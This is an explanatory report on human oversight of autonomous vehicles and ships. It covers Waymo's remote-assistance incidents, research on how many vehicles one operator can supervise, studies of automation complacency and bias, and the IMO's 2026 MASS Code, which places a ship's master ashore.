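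All seven companies assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo wrote that its software can reject a suggestion "if it deems it appropriate", and Zoox that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". This protection works well when the advice contradicts what the car can measure, such as when an agent suggests a path through a parked lorry that the lidar detects. It works less well when the car requested help because its sensors left it unsure, since it then has little evidence for rejecting a wrong answer.

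### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off, and Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around it, close to children getting off (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In Austin, Texas, officials counted at least 19 illegal passes between the start of the school year and December 2025, when Waymo recalled its software (Shepardson, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, 2026). The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but the company refused.

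The next known incident in Austin involved a person as well as the software. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

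A Waymo robotaxi sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind followed it, and nobody was hurt.

Shepardson reports that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's query, while the NTSB gives only the order of events. If so, the software counted other drivers' violations as evidence that the law didn't apply. Either way, the software's first action was right, and the person's answer replaced it with the wrong one. Waiting was also safe, and the car would presumably have stayed where it was if the agent hadn't replied.

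Investigators have not yet explained why the agent said no. The senator's office asked whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither seems likely to be the main cause. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo accepts foreign licences only from agents overseas. The connection to Waymo's American agents has an average delay of 150 milliseconds, whereas a bus displays its signals for many seconds.

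The question itself may have contributed, because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. If the agent answers "no", it's unclear which part they are denying. An agent who clicks through many such prompts might also treat a school bus like any other obstacle. Two separate questions would take slightly longer to answer but would make a careless reply easier to catch.

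The software also seems to have given the answer too much weight. Suppose the car's own evidence made it 90% likely that the signals were active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "no", the chance that the signals are active is still

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 32%.

With these illustrative figures, the car should keep waiting or ask a second agent. A sensible rule would demand much stronger evidence for moving than for staying put, because a wrong "no" could kill a child, while a wrong "yes" would delay the car by a few seconds.

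Human drivers also often pass school buses illegally. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin had people at the wheel, and School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites an estimate of 39.3 million illegal passes in the United States in a year. The safety researcher Phil Koopman thinks Waymo's record was still worse. His rough calculation in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* is that its cars broke this law perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. That figure is uncertain, since Austin's buses carry cameras that catch offenders and most buses elsewhere may not. Koopman also makes a better-supported point, that the violations continued after Waymo had twice announced a fix.

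### What the companies told the Senate

Senator Markey had written to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox in February 2026 with 14 questions about their remote staff. All seven refused to disclose how often these staff help the cars. Markey favours stricter regulation, and the report reflects that, but the missing figures are a serious gap. Without the number of requests, nobody outside the companies can calculate whether agents give wrong answers at an alarming rate, such as one in a thousand, or a remarkably low one, such as one in ten million.

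Waymo was the only company with agents overseas, some of them in the Philippines. These agents make up half of its remote workforce and need a driving licence from where they live, but not an American one. The report objects partly because their connection is slower, with an average delay of 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for agents in the United States. The extra fifth of a second per round trip hardly matters when an agent takes several seconds to answer a question. Knowledge of traffic law where the cars drive matters more, because an agent who has never driven in Texas may not know what a school bus's stop arm requires. The company could teach this without requiring an American driving test.

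Delay matters much more when the remote person drives. Tesla told the senator that its staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. At that speed, a car moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, the delay at which some research suggests remote driving becomes dangerous. Tesla did not disclose its delays. Other companies' averages ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds one way, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. A single number can mislead because delay can differ by direction. At Motional, information took 300 milliseconds to travel from the car to the agent but only 80 to travel back.

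The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote drivers or remote assistants. Draft rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2025) cover their qualifications and training.

### When the car doesn't know that it should ask

Remote assistance can't help with a mistake that the software hasn't detected. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her too, and stopped. It then started to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

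The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact on the car's side. The car was designed to pull out of traffic after such an impact. Anyone who saw the woman under the car would have told it to stay still, but it began to move without waiting for advice. Even an agent who was watching would have had only seconds to stop the drag. The car needed a rule against moving after hitting a person until somebody had checked. In Santa Monica, the Waymo stopped in its lane and moved to the kerb only later, with directions from an agent.

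California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision. The state objected both to the car's behavior and to Cruise's first accounts to regulators, which had left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Waymo's trouble on freeways also came from failing to recognise the situation. The company began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones around Phoenix six times, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo paused freeway trips and recalled 3,871 cars to update their software. It told NHTSA (2026) that the cars had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding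 other hazards.

When a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, nothing prompts it to request help from a remote agent. Several cars may make the same mistake on the same night because they all run the same software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists changes meant to help Waymo identify planned construction zones beforehand and give remote agents more ways to assist a car that had entered one. The added remote assistance could shorten an incursion but not prevent it. At 65 mph, a car travels about 290 metres in the ten seconds an agent might need to understand the scene, and people may be working on the road.

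The changes weren't enough. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that three Waymos entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 were holding back traffic while others cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a Waymo that edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars, paused, and returned to the queue after officers closed the gap.

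On 11 November, the state barred Waymo from driverless operation on freeways, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions, then paused freeway rides in its other cities too. To resume driverless freeway operation in the state, it must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The state's decision doesn't depend on how good the remote agents are, which seems right, since the cars have to recognise a closure before an agent can help much.

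### When hundreds of cars ask at once

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 put traffic lights out across much of the city, and hundreds of Waymos stalled, some in junctions where they blocked emergency vehicles, according to School Bus Fleet. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote agent to confirm this. The company had added the check as a precaution when its service was small. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests within a short time that a backlog formed, and cars that could probably have driven on safely stood still until they received confirmation.

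Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can handle 140 requests a minute. That is enough when requests arrive at random from different cities. But if 500 cars in one city request help within the same minute, the last one waits more than three and a half minutes, and traffic may have backed up behind it by then.

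Hiring enough agents for the worst evening of the year would be expensive, and most of them would be idle on other days. Waymo instead gave the software more authority, supplying its cars with information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That is probably the better response to a shortage of human attention when the rule is as simple as a four-way stop, but it would be much harder to justify for school buses.

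Stalled robotaxis make work for people who never agreed to supervise them. School Bus Fleet reports that an Austin police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo, and that emergency workers had dealt with at least six similar cases. A robotaxi's fallback is usually to stop or pull over, which is safe for its passengers but may be unsafe for others, depending on where the car stops.

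### What Waymo's crash figures measure

Waymo has strong evidence that its cars crash less than people do. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's comparison for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, 95% fewer that caused serious injuries, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. These differences give a passenger good reason to choose a Waymo over an average driver.

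The comparison is limited because Waymo made it and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that the company changes its software and vehicles so often that the older miles may not describe today's cars. Koopman makes a similar argument about the school buses. Either the fault was new in the autumn of 2025 and the earlier safe miles could not have revealed it, or it was already there and went unnoticed. The total mileage is also still small for measuring the rarest outcomes. American drivers have about 1.2 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only about three over the same distance.

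The figures also measure the car and its agents together. They suggest that bad advice doesn't often lead to injury, but they don't show how good the agents are. The crash rate could be the same whether the agents are excellent or are mediocre and have little effect because the cars seldom need them. The figures also leave out the failures in Austin, on Route 101 and during the power cut, because nobody was injured in them.

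Testing the human part of the system would require other data: how often the cars request help, how long they wait for an answer, how often the agent is wrong, and how often the software rejects a wrong answer. Waymo could also insert questions with known answers into its agents' normal work. This would reveal even an occasional error, such as misjudging one school bus in 200, without putting a child at risk.

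### Who decides

In both kinds of car, people choose the destination, and the company decides where and in what conditions the software may drive. The software makes nearly all the driving decisions without human input.

The two arrangements differ most in what happens when a person's decision conflicts with the software's. The operator in Tempe could take over at any moment by steering, braking or pressing a knob, and the software would disengage immediately. A Waymo agent can only give advice, which the software may reject. Even so, the agent in Austin changed what the car did with a single word. The Tempe operator had far more authority on paper but used it only 0.02 seconds before the impact.

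Police and emergency officials also have a claim to command a robotaxi. A police officer can direct a human driver with a raised hand, but the officers on Interstate 280 had to block the car with their own vehicles. Police can issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks the law, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. California's updated rules also let emergency officials declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave or stay out of, according to Sierra Daily News. A zone can keep cars away from a fire that lasts for hours, but it is less useful for clearing debris from a road, because that work may be finished before anyone has sent out the boundaries.

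A driver at the wheel can carry on as before if the link fails. Several companies told the Senate inquiry that a robotaxi that can't reach a remote agent in time is often designed to pull over or otherwise stop safely. The car then has to find a safe place to stop on its own, perhaps in the same situation that triggered its request for help.

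## Experiments on how many vehicles and errors one supervisor can handle

The San Francisco power cut showed that one remote agent can look after dozens of Waymos only if few of them need help at once. Companies also want one person to supervise several ships, air taxis or drones, because removing the crew saves much less money if every vehicle still needs its own operator. Researchers have tried to measure how many vehicles a person has time to supervise and how often they notice the automation's errors.

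### The fan-out estimate

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its *neglect time*, which is how long a person can ignore it before its performance becomes unacceptable. *Interaction time* is how long the person then spends putting it right. Together they give an upper limit on the number of vehicles per operator, called the fan-out:

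fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

The operator attends to one vehicle while the others run unattended, which is why the formula adds one.

The formula fits a well-known proposal that one remote operator should oversee six cargo ships. The proposal came from MUNIN, a 2012–2015 European research project on unmanned ships. Porathe (2022), in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*, recalls designing the project's shore control centre, where three control rooms of six operators each would have looked after about 100 ships. Every hour, an operator would spend ten minutes "virtually onboard" each ship, checking its main readings. Each ship would then run unattended for 50 minutes, so the fan-out is 50/10 + 1 = 6.

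Six ten-minute visits fill the hour. If two ships each need half an hour of help at once, one of them waits 30 minutes, and the other four go up to an hour longer than planned without a visit. The operator can then catch up only by skipping or shortening visits. MUNIN did assume one supervisor for every five operators, according to SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, and a supervisor could presumably take over a ship in an emergency. The project also meant the figure of six ships per operator only for open ocean with very little traffic, and expected operators to take fewer elsewhere.

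Porathe now jokes that five ships and a ten-minute coffee break would be better. Even five may be too many. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance got much worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Five ships would keep an operator busy for 83% of each hour, and four for 67%.

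A low average workload doesn't rule out overlapping calls either. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots to handle objects, estimates that ten robots learning to handle a test tube would occupy a shared operator 30.8% of the time, but warns that such averages don't limit simultaneous alerts or waiting times. Likewise, if each of six ships independently needed urgent help 2% of the time, two or more would need it at once about 0.6% of the time, or 50 hours a year. Emergencies are often not independent, since one storm or failed satellite link can affect every ship an operator supervises.

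### Adding the time that vehicles wait

Cummings and Mitchell argued that the basic formula is too optimistic because it assumes the operator responds immediately. A vehicle in trouble may have to wait while the operator finishes with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. They added this waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

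If each of the MUNIN ships waited an average of five minutes for attention, the estimate would fall from six to about four (50/15 + 1).

To measure waiting, the researchers had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Most were officer cadets or serving military personnel, and nine had flown aircraft. After up to two hours of training, each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. They also compared four versions of the software, with three people using each.

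Drones waited mostly because the operator had not noticed that they needed attention, which accounted for 63% of waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including waiting time reduced the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The reduction was smallest for a version that armed and fired the drones' weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, but operators using it still lost time by failing to notice other problems.

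The largest cut came from a version meant to prevent overload. It highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to reschedule, but solving one conflict sometimes created another. Operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the experiment shows that a decision aid can take up the attention it was supposed to save.

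Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found another ambiguity in the older formulas. Neglect time combines how long a robot can safely run alone with how long its operator chooses to leave it alone. A ship that could run unattended for 50 minutes might have an anxious operator who checks it every 20, which would reduce the fan-out to only three. In three experiments, a model that treated these two times separately predicted capacity much more accurately. Perkins also found that commanding robots in groups lets one person handle more of them but makes it harder to observe and direct individual robots.

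### Why the published limits differ so much

Experiments have produced very different limits on how many vehicles one person can control, largely because the operators had different jobs. Cummings and Mitchell list simulations in which people controlled from one to 12 drones. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding robots to a simulated search levelled off at about eight. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which operators could redirect up to 16 missiles before their performance suffered, close to the 17 aircraft that air traffic controllers handled well in other studies. A missile that needs only an occasional new target takes much less attention than a drone whose operator must plan its route.

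In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) measured what six professional drone pilots still knew about their vehicles while supervising up to 15 simulated drones that were inspecting buildings. The pilots wore a headset that displayed the drones in a miniature three-dimensional city. They kept track of the situation with five to ten drones, but with more, they mostly waited for alerts and reacted to them. An operator can work this way for a long time, but will probably miss any problem that doesn't set off an alert.

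*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) reports that its researchers knew of no published demonstration of one operator reliably supervising several ships with acceptable performance in realistic conditions.

### One commander and a swarm

DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) program tested much larger numbers of vehicles in the field. Its last exercise took place in November 2021 at a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can.

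The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a tabletop model. The team had written a mission plan beforehand, and the commander started its phases and added orders such as "survey this building". Software chose suitable drones or ground robots for each order, and the vehicles planned their own routes. The commander could select an individual vehicle but usually worked with groups, so the original form of fan-out, with one interaction per robot, doesn't describe the job well.

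Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, while a microphone and a noise meter recorded speech and background sound. Neural networks trained on an earlier laboratory task converted these measurements into a workload score, and 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable scores from 12 shifts, 377 counted as overload, which is about 3%, or about half an hour out of 17 hours.

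Overload was much more common when the team had to impress visitors. On 16 November, the team had 91 real vehicles ready and tried to keep as many as possible moving during the first 35 minutes. Vehicles blocked one another over the launch area. The commander would normally have let them clear the blockage themselves, but started giving orders sooner because people were watching. In that period, 16.2% of the scores indicated overload. The longest continuous overload lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds and came after the visitors had left, when the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries.

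The result comes from only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system since 2017. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from a model for the visual part of the workload, which one commander considered the most important part. The noise meter also failed repeatedly. Stress may have inflated some scores by raising the commander's heart rate, and the missing visual data may have hidden other moments of overload.

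The figure of 100 vehicles is a cumulative count. After the visitors left, the team added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated, over the rest of the shift, but not necessarily all at once. Other people watched for safety hazards, swapped batteries and relayed radio messages. The exercise shows that one trained person can direct a large swarm through a prepared mission with help on the ground, but its workload scores don't measure how many of the swarm's mistakes the commander would have caught.

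### Three air taxis

A passenger aircraft needs much more individual attention than a small drone in a swarm. Wisk (2026), a Boeing subsidiary developing an air taxi without a pilot on board, announced in July that one supervisor on the ground had managed three aircraft in a simulation with NASA. AIN (2026) reports that Wisk considers this ratio essential to making the service affordable.

*Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) describes a test in which simulated aircraft flew fixed routes between two airfields in the San Francisco Bay Area, among conventional traffic. Supervisors at Wisk's laboratory talked to air traffic controllers at a NASA simulator, who used their existing procedures. The scenarios included routine flights and things going wrong. Researchers measured how quickly the supervisors answered, how long tasks were delayed, how well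 the supervisors understood the situation and how hard they found the work.

According to Aerospace America, Wisk concluded from four days of simulations that one person can safely manage three aircraft. The article gives no scores for any of the measures, so it is hard to tell how much more work the supervisors could have handled. The most informative figures would compare the same supervisors' performance with one, two and three aircraft, and show what happened when two aircraft had emergencies at the same time. A supervisor can hold only one radio conversation at a time, so a second aircraft may have to wait even if its software is working properly.

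### Missing the machine's mistakes

An operator with plenty of time may still fail to notice an error. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews decades of experiments on this problem. In the standard laboratory task, a participant steers a cursor and manages fuel by hand while a computer monitors engine gauges and corrects faults. Occasionally the computer fails to correct a fault, and the participant is supposed to notice.

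In an influential 1993 version, participants caught only about a third of these failures when the computer's reliability stayed constant, compared with about four-fifths when it kept switching between high and low. People who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them. Parasuraman and Manzey therefore attribute complacency mainly to where people direct their attention. When several tasks compete for it, people look less often at the one that seems to run well without them.

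It can be sensible for an operator not to check every output of a decision aid. If the aid is right 99% of the time and each check takes a minute, finding each error takes an average of 100 minutes of checking, but missing one could sink a ship.

In a 2008 experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, Manzey's team tested automation bias by giving participants an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated plant. The aid improved their performance at finding faults and at a second task, but when it gave a wrong diagnosis, about half followed it. Those with the most automated version also did worse when they had to return to manual work.

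Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and beginners. Simple practice did not remove complacency, and instructions to check the automation did not reliably prevent people from following its bad advice. Automation bias also affected teams, so adding a second person is not a complete safeguard.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As automation took over more of a task, people performed better in routine conditions and found the work easier, but they understood the situation less well, and they performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The drawbacks were greatest when a system went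 from analysing information to choosing or carrying out actions.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect among licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find it. Unlike a student doing an unfamiliar computer task, real operators have years of training, written procedures and colleagues to consult, any of which might protect them when automation fails.

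Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the nuclear study was not a proper test of the effect. If the lumberjack effect holds in real work, vehicle designers should sometimes leave a decision to the operator even when software decides better under normal conditions. If it doesn't, they can automate more and invest in training. A convincing test would need experienced crews, several degrees of automation, and unexpected failures of the automation itself.

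For now, the laboratory result is probably a better guide to a lone operator with many vehicles, while the nuclear result may apply more to a well-staffed control room. MUNIN's plan falls somewhere between the two, because several operators shared a room but each had separate ships.

### Friend or enemy: an experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested reliance on AI with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants first decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers varied how they described the adviser, including how well tested and how confident it was.

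People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to follow it. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. If soldiers respond the same way, a short introductory course could make them trust AI more without helping them spot its errors. Patriot crews had a related problem because their training had taught them to trust the system.

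The participants were ordinary adults answering a survey, with no lives at stake and no superior officer to report to. The large sample makes the pattern across levels of knowledge more credible than it would be in a small laboratory study, but the survey can't show how a trained crew would behave when tired on a night shift.

### How long a takeover takes

The best measurements of how quickly people take over from automation come from cars. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. The average time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for different experimental conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when a sound or vibration alerted them, and when they had taken over earlier in the experiment. They were slower when holding a device or looking away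 from the road.

These figures mostly measure how long drivers took to start steering or braking, and a driver can do either before understanding what is wrong. Most of the experiments also included a request to take over, which drivers don't get when the software fails to detect its mistake.

Remote operators at sea may need much longer. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites survey results suggesting that an operator might take minutes to respond and understand the situation, including the time to walk to the controls. The shipping magazine Hansa (2021) describes a disagreement between engineers and human-factors specialists over whether to allow six seconds or six minutes for a handover, with the engineers favouring the shorter time. At 15 knots, a ship travels 46 metres in six seconds and 2.8 kilometres in six minutes, so the choice determines how early the software must alert the operator.

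### Tests of four remedies

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants chose between plans that software proposed for a group of unmanned vehicles. When the display included the software's reasons and its uncertainty, participants were better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones, with no measurable increase in workload.

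Porathe has designed a similar display for ships. When a ship needs attention, the screen shows the problem, the collision rule that applies, the software's planned action and a countdown until it acts. If the operator doesn't respond or the link fails, the ship carries out the plan. Porathe had not yet tested the display with operators, and notes that it can't appear if the software fails to detect the problem. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) examines 100 studies relevant to autonomous ships and proposes explanations that change according to the operator's workload. That might prevent overload, but an operator under stress would have to read a display whose content keeps changing.

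*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people made decisions about the nutrition of meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to either make their own choice before seeing the AI's answer, wait for the answer, or click to ask for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who were given the answer with an explanation. They also liked the system less, and those who already enjoyed thinking hard benefited most.

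A forced check takes time, so it reduces the number of vehicles one person can supervise. If the check added two minutes to each ten-minute visit in MUNIN's hourly schedule, the fan-out would drop from six to five (48/12 + 1). A company could save this time by requiring checks only for actions that are hard to undo.

In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy gave the engine-monitoring task back to participants for ten minutes in the middle of a session. After the computer took over again, these participants caught more of its failures than those who had the task automated throughout. This supports Bainbridge's recommendation of regular hands-on control, at least over a short period.

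Software can also adjust the division of work according to how busy the operator is. Adams and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory study in which software did this for people supervising a simulated remotely piloted aircraft, using the same kind of workload estimate as in OFFSET. The participants' overall performance improved. However, a system that changes its own level of autonomy can cause new mode errors, because the operator may not realise which tasks the software has just taken over or handed back.

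**Training with failures.** In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained engineering students to use a fault-finding aid. Some saw it make mistakes during training, while the others were only told that it could. Those who had seen the mistakes later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but this did not clearly reduce the number who followed a wrong one. A person can look at the right evidence and still lack the expertise to recognise what it means. Hawley's training for Patriot crews was more ambitious because it also aimed to build that expertise.

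None of these remedies helps in every case. An explanation helps when the software detects that a decision is needed, while time spent on manual control may help an operator notice a problem the software has missed. A control room could use both if it has enough staff.

### From a half-hour session to a long watch

Events in Cummings and Mitchell's harder session required operators to replan about every two minutes, whereas a remote operator supervising ships on a quiet ocean might go weeks without a serious fault. Porathe expects keeping operators alert to be the bigger difficulty, and thinks one person could safely monitor more than one ship on uneventful days. Hansa predicts that operators will get bored watching well-functioning ships week after week, then face a flood of information when an alarm sounds.

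Researchers put many faults into short sessions because realistic experiments would take too long. If serious faults occurred once in 500 hours of watch, observing 20 of them would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work by one person. Comparing two displays would double that. Short sessions are adequate for judging which display is better, but they give a poor estimate of how often an operator will miss a fault in service.

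Frequent faults probably make laboratory participants more watchful than real operators, because they learn to expect trouble. Short sessions also leave out most of the boredom and fatigue. Both are likely to make supervision look safer than it is. Using students may make it look less safe, because trained operators know which readings matter and what a fault looks like. But experience doesn't prevent complacency, so a company that hires former ship's officers can't assume they will stay alert through a long, quiet watch.

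Shipping companies could insert simulated faults into ordinary shifts, just as Waymo could test its remote agents with questions whose answers it already knows. Airport security already uses software that adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags, which tests screeners and also gives them something to find. A ship operator might face a false engine alarm once a week or, as a harder test, a simulated gradual drift off course with no alarm. The exercise would have to end as soon as a real ship needed help.

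Adding vehicles gradually gives companies time to do this. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that Massterly, a Norwegian ship operator, received approval to run one vessel from shore in July 2025 and two per operator that October, before reaching three in 2026. On MUNIN's schedule of ten minutes per ship each hour, three ships would keep an operator busy for half the time. The other half leaves time to handle an emergency on one of them, if the operator notices it.

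## Ships: the 2026 code that keeps a master in command from shore

A company that supervises three ships from one desk on land needs to know who is legally in command of each. On a conventional ship, that is the master, or captain, who answers for the safety of the ship and everyone aboard. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, resolution MSC.595(111), lets the master of an autonomous or remotely operated cargo ship work ashore. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. It isn't binding, so each government decides whether to apply it to the ships it registers.

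### Which ships it covers

The code covers cargo ships that fall under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, and the centres that operate them from land. It excludes passenger ships, high-speed craft, warships, and government ships that aren't in commercial service. IMO invites governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to cargo ships under 500 gross tonnage.

A ship comes under the code only if software or people ashore replace or supplement work that the crew would otherwise do on board, and the government that registers the ship decides that the ordinary rules are impracticable or insufficient. A good autopilot doesn't meet this test by itself. The code applies to each function separately, so if a fully crewed ship lets software keep the lookout at night, the code governs the lookout but not the crew's handling of the cargo.

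Governments negotiated the code for nearly a decade. According to MarineLink's *MSC 109 Advances Autonomous Ship Code*, IMO's safety committee finished the chapters on risk assessment, connectivity, and search and rescue fairly early, then moved the planned adoption of the code to May 2026. MarineLink also reports that the committee had finished 18 chapters by mid-2025, and that the main one left was on the human element.

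### A master in the office

The master must be a person and is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times, no matter how much of the work software does. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) stresses that this holds even when the master is not on board. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time. If anyone is on board, the master should be too.

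The code keeps the old principle of the master's "overriding authority", under which the company can't overrule the master on safety. A fleet manager in the same building couldn't order the master to keep to schedule in a storm. The master has to approve the voyage plan, even if software wrote it, and the software can't change the plan without that approval. The software may steer within set limits around the planned route, and should alert the master if conditions call for departing from the plan.

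The rule that puts the master on board whenever other people are there makes no exception for rescued survivors. Under the code, a crewless ship should have a plan for helping people in distress, and rescue equipment they can use without a crew. If it picks up survivors from a lifeboat, it has people on board while its master is still ashore. The code also calls for a way for survivors to talk to the remote centre, so its drafters presumably didn't expect the master to join them.

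The code also sets no limit on how many ships one master may command, which leaves room for proposals such as MUNIN's six ships per operator. A centre with several ships needs a watchkeeping plan that every government concerned has approved. When an emergency alarm sounds on a ship, the master should be able to take control of it until the emergency is over. If alarms sound on two ships at once, the master will have to hand one ship to somebody else, who then has to learn what is happening on it.

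### What chapter 8 asks for

Chapter 8 of IMO's code lists what a company has to work out before a ship sails. The examples here are invented.

| Part of the chapter | What it sets out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations | The ship, its systems, and how people monitor it and intervene | A crewless ship carries containers between two North Sea ports, and a centre on land supervises it |
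| Operational envelope | The conditions in which the ship as a whole can operate safely | Waves up to 4 metres, at most five ships within six nautical miles, no break in the link longer than two minutes |
| Modes of operation | Which functions are autonomous or remote, who performs and supervises each, and from where | An operator ashore steers in port, and software steers at sea while an operator supervises |
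| Fallback state | What the ship does when it leaves the envelope | Keep clear of other ships, then wait in open water |
| Contingency plans | What to do if the situation gets beyond the fallback | Anchor if the water is shallow enough, and call a tug |

A single fault doesn't have to trigger the fallback. If one of two radars fails and the ship can still operate safely with the other, it is in a "degraded state" and may carry on. The fallback state begins only when the ship as a whole leaves its envelope. Designers must define in advance how the ship enters that state, what it does there and how it recovers, and they must be able to test all of this. They must also show that the fallback doesn't create an intolerable risk. Some ships will need several independent fallbacks, since one that relies on anchoring won't work in deep water.

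The code doesn't prescribe a particular fallback for a lost link, whereas many drones fly home by default. The company proposes one, and the government that registers the ship approves it. Two ships that lose their links in the same strait may therefore behave quite differently, and the crew of a nearby ship may not know what to expect.

### Understand, verify, override

Under chapter 8, everyone responsible for managing the ship's operation, aboard or ashore, should be able to understand and interpret what the system reports, supervise it and verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override it if required. They should always be able and prepared to take over an autonomous function without risk to the outcome of the task.

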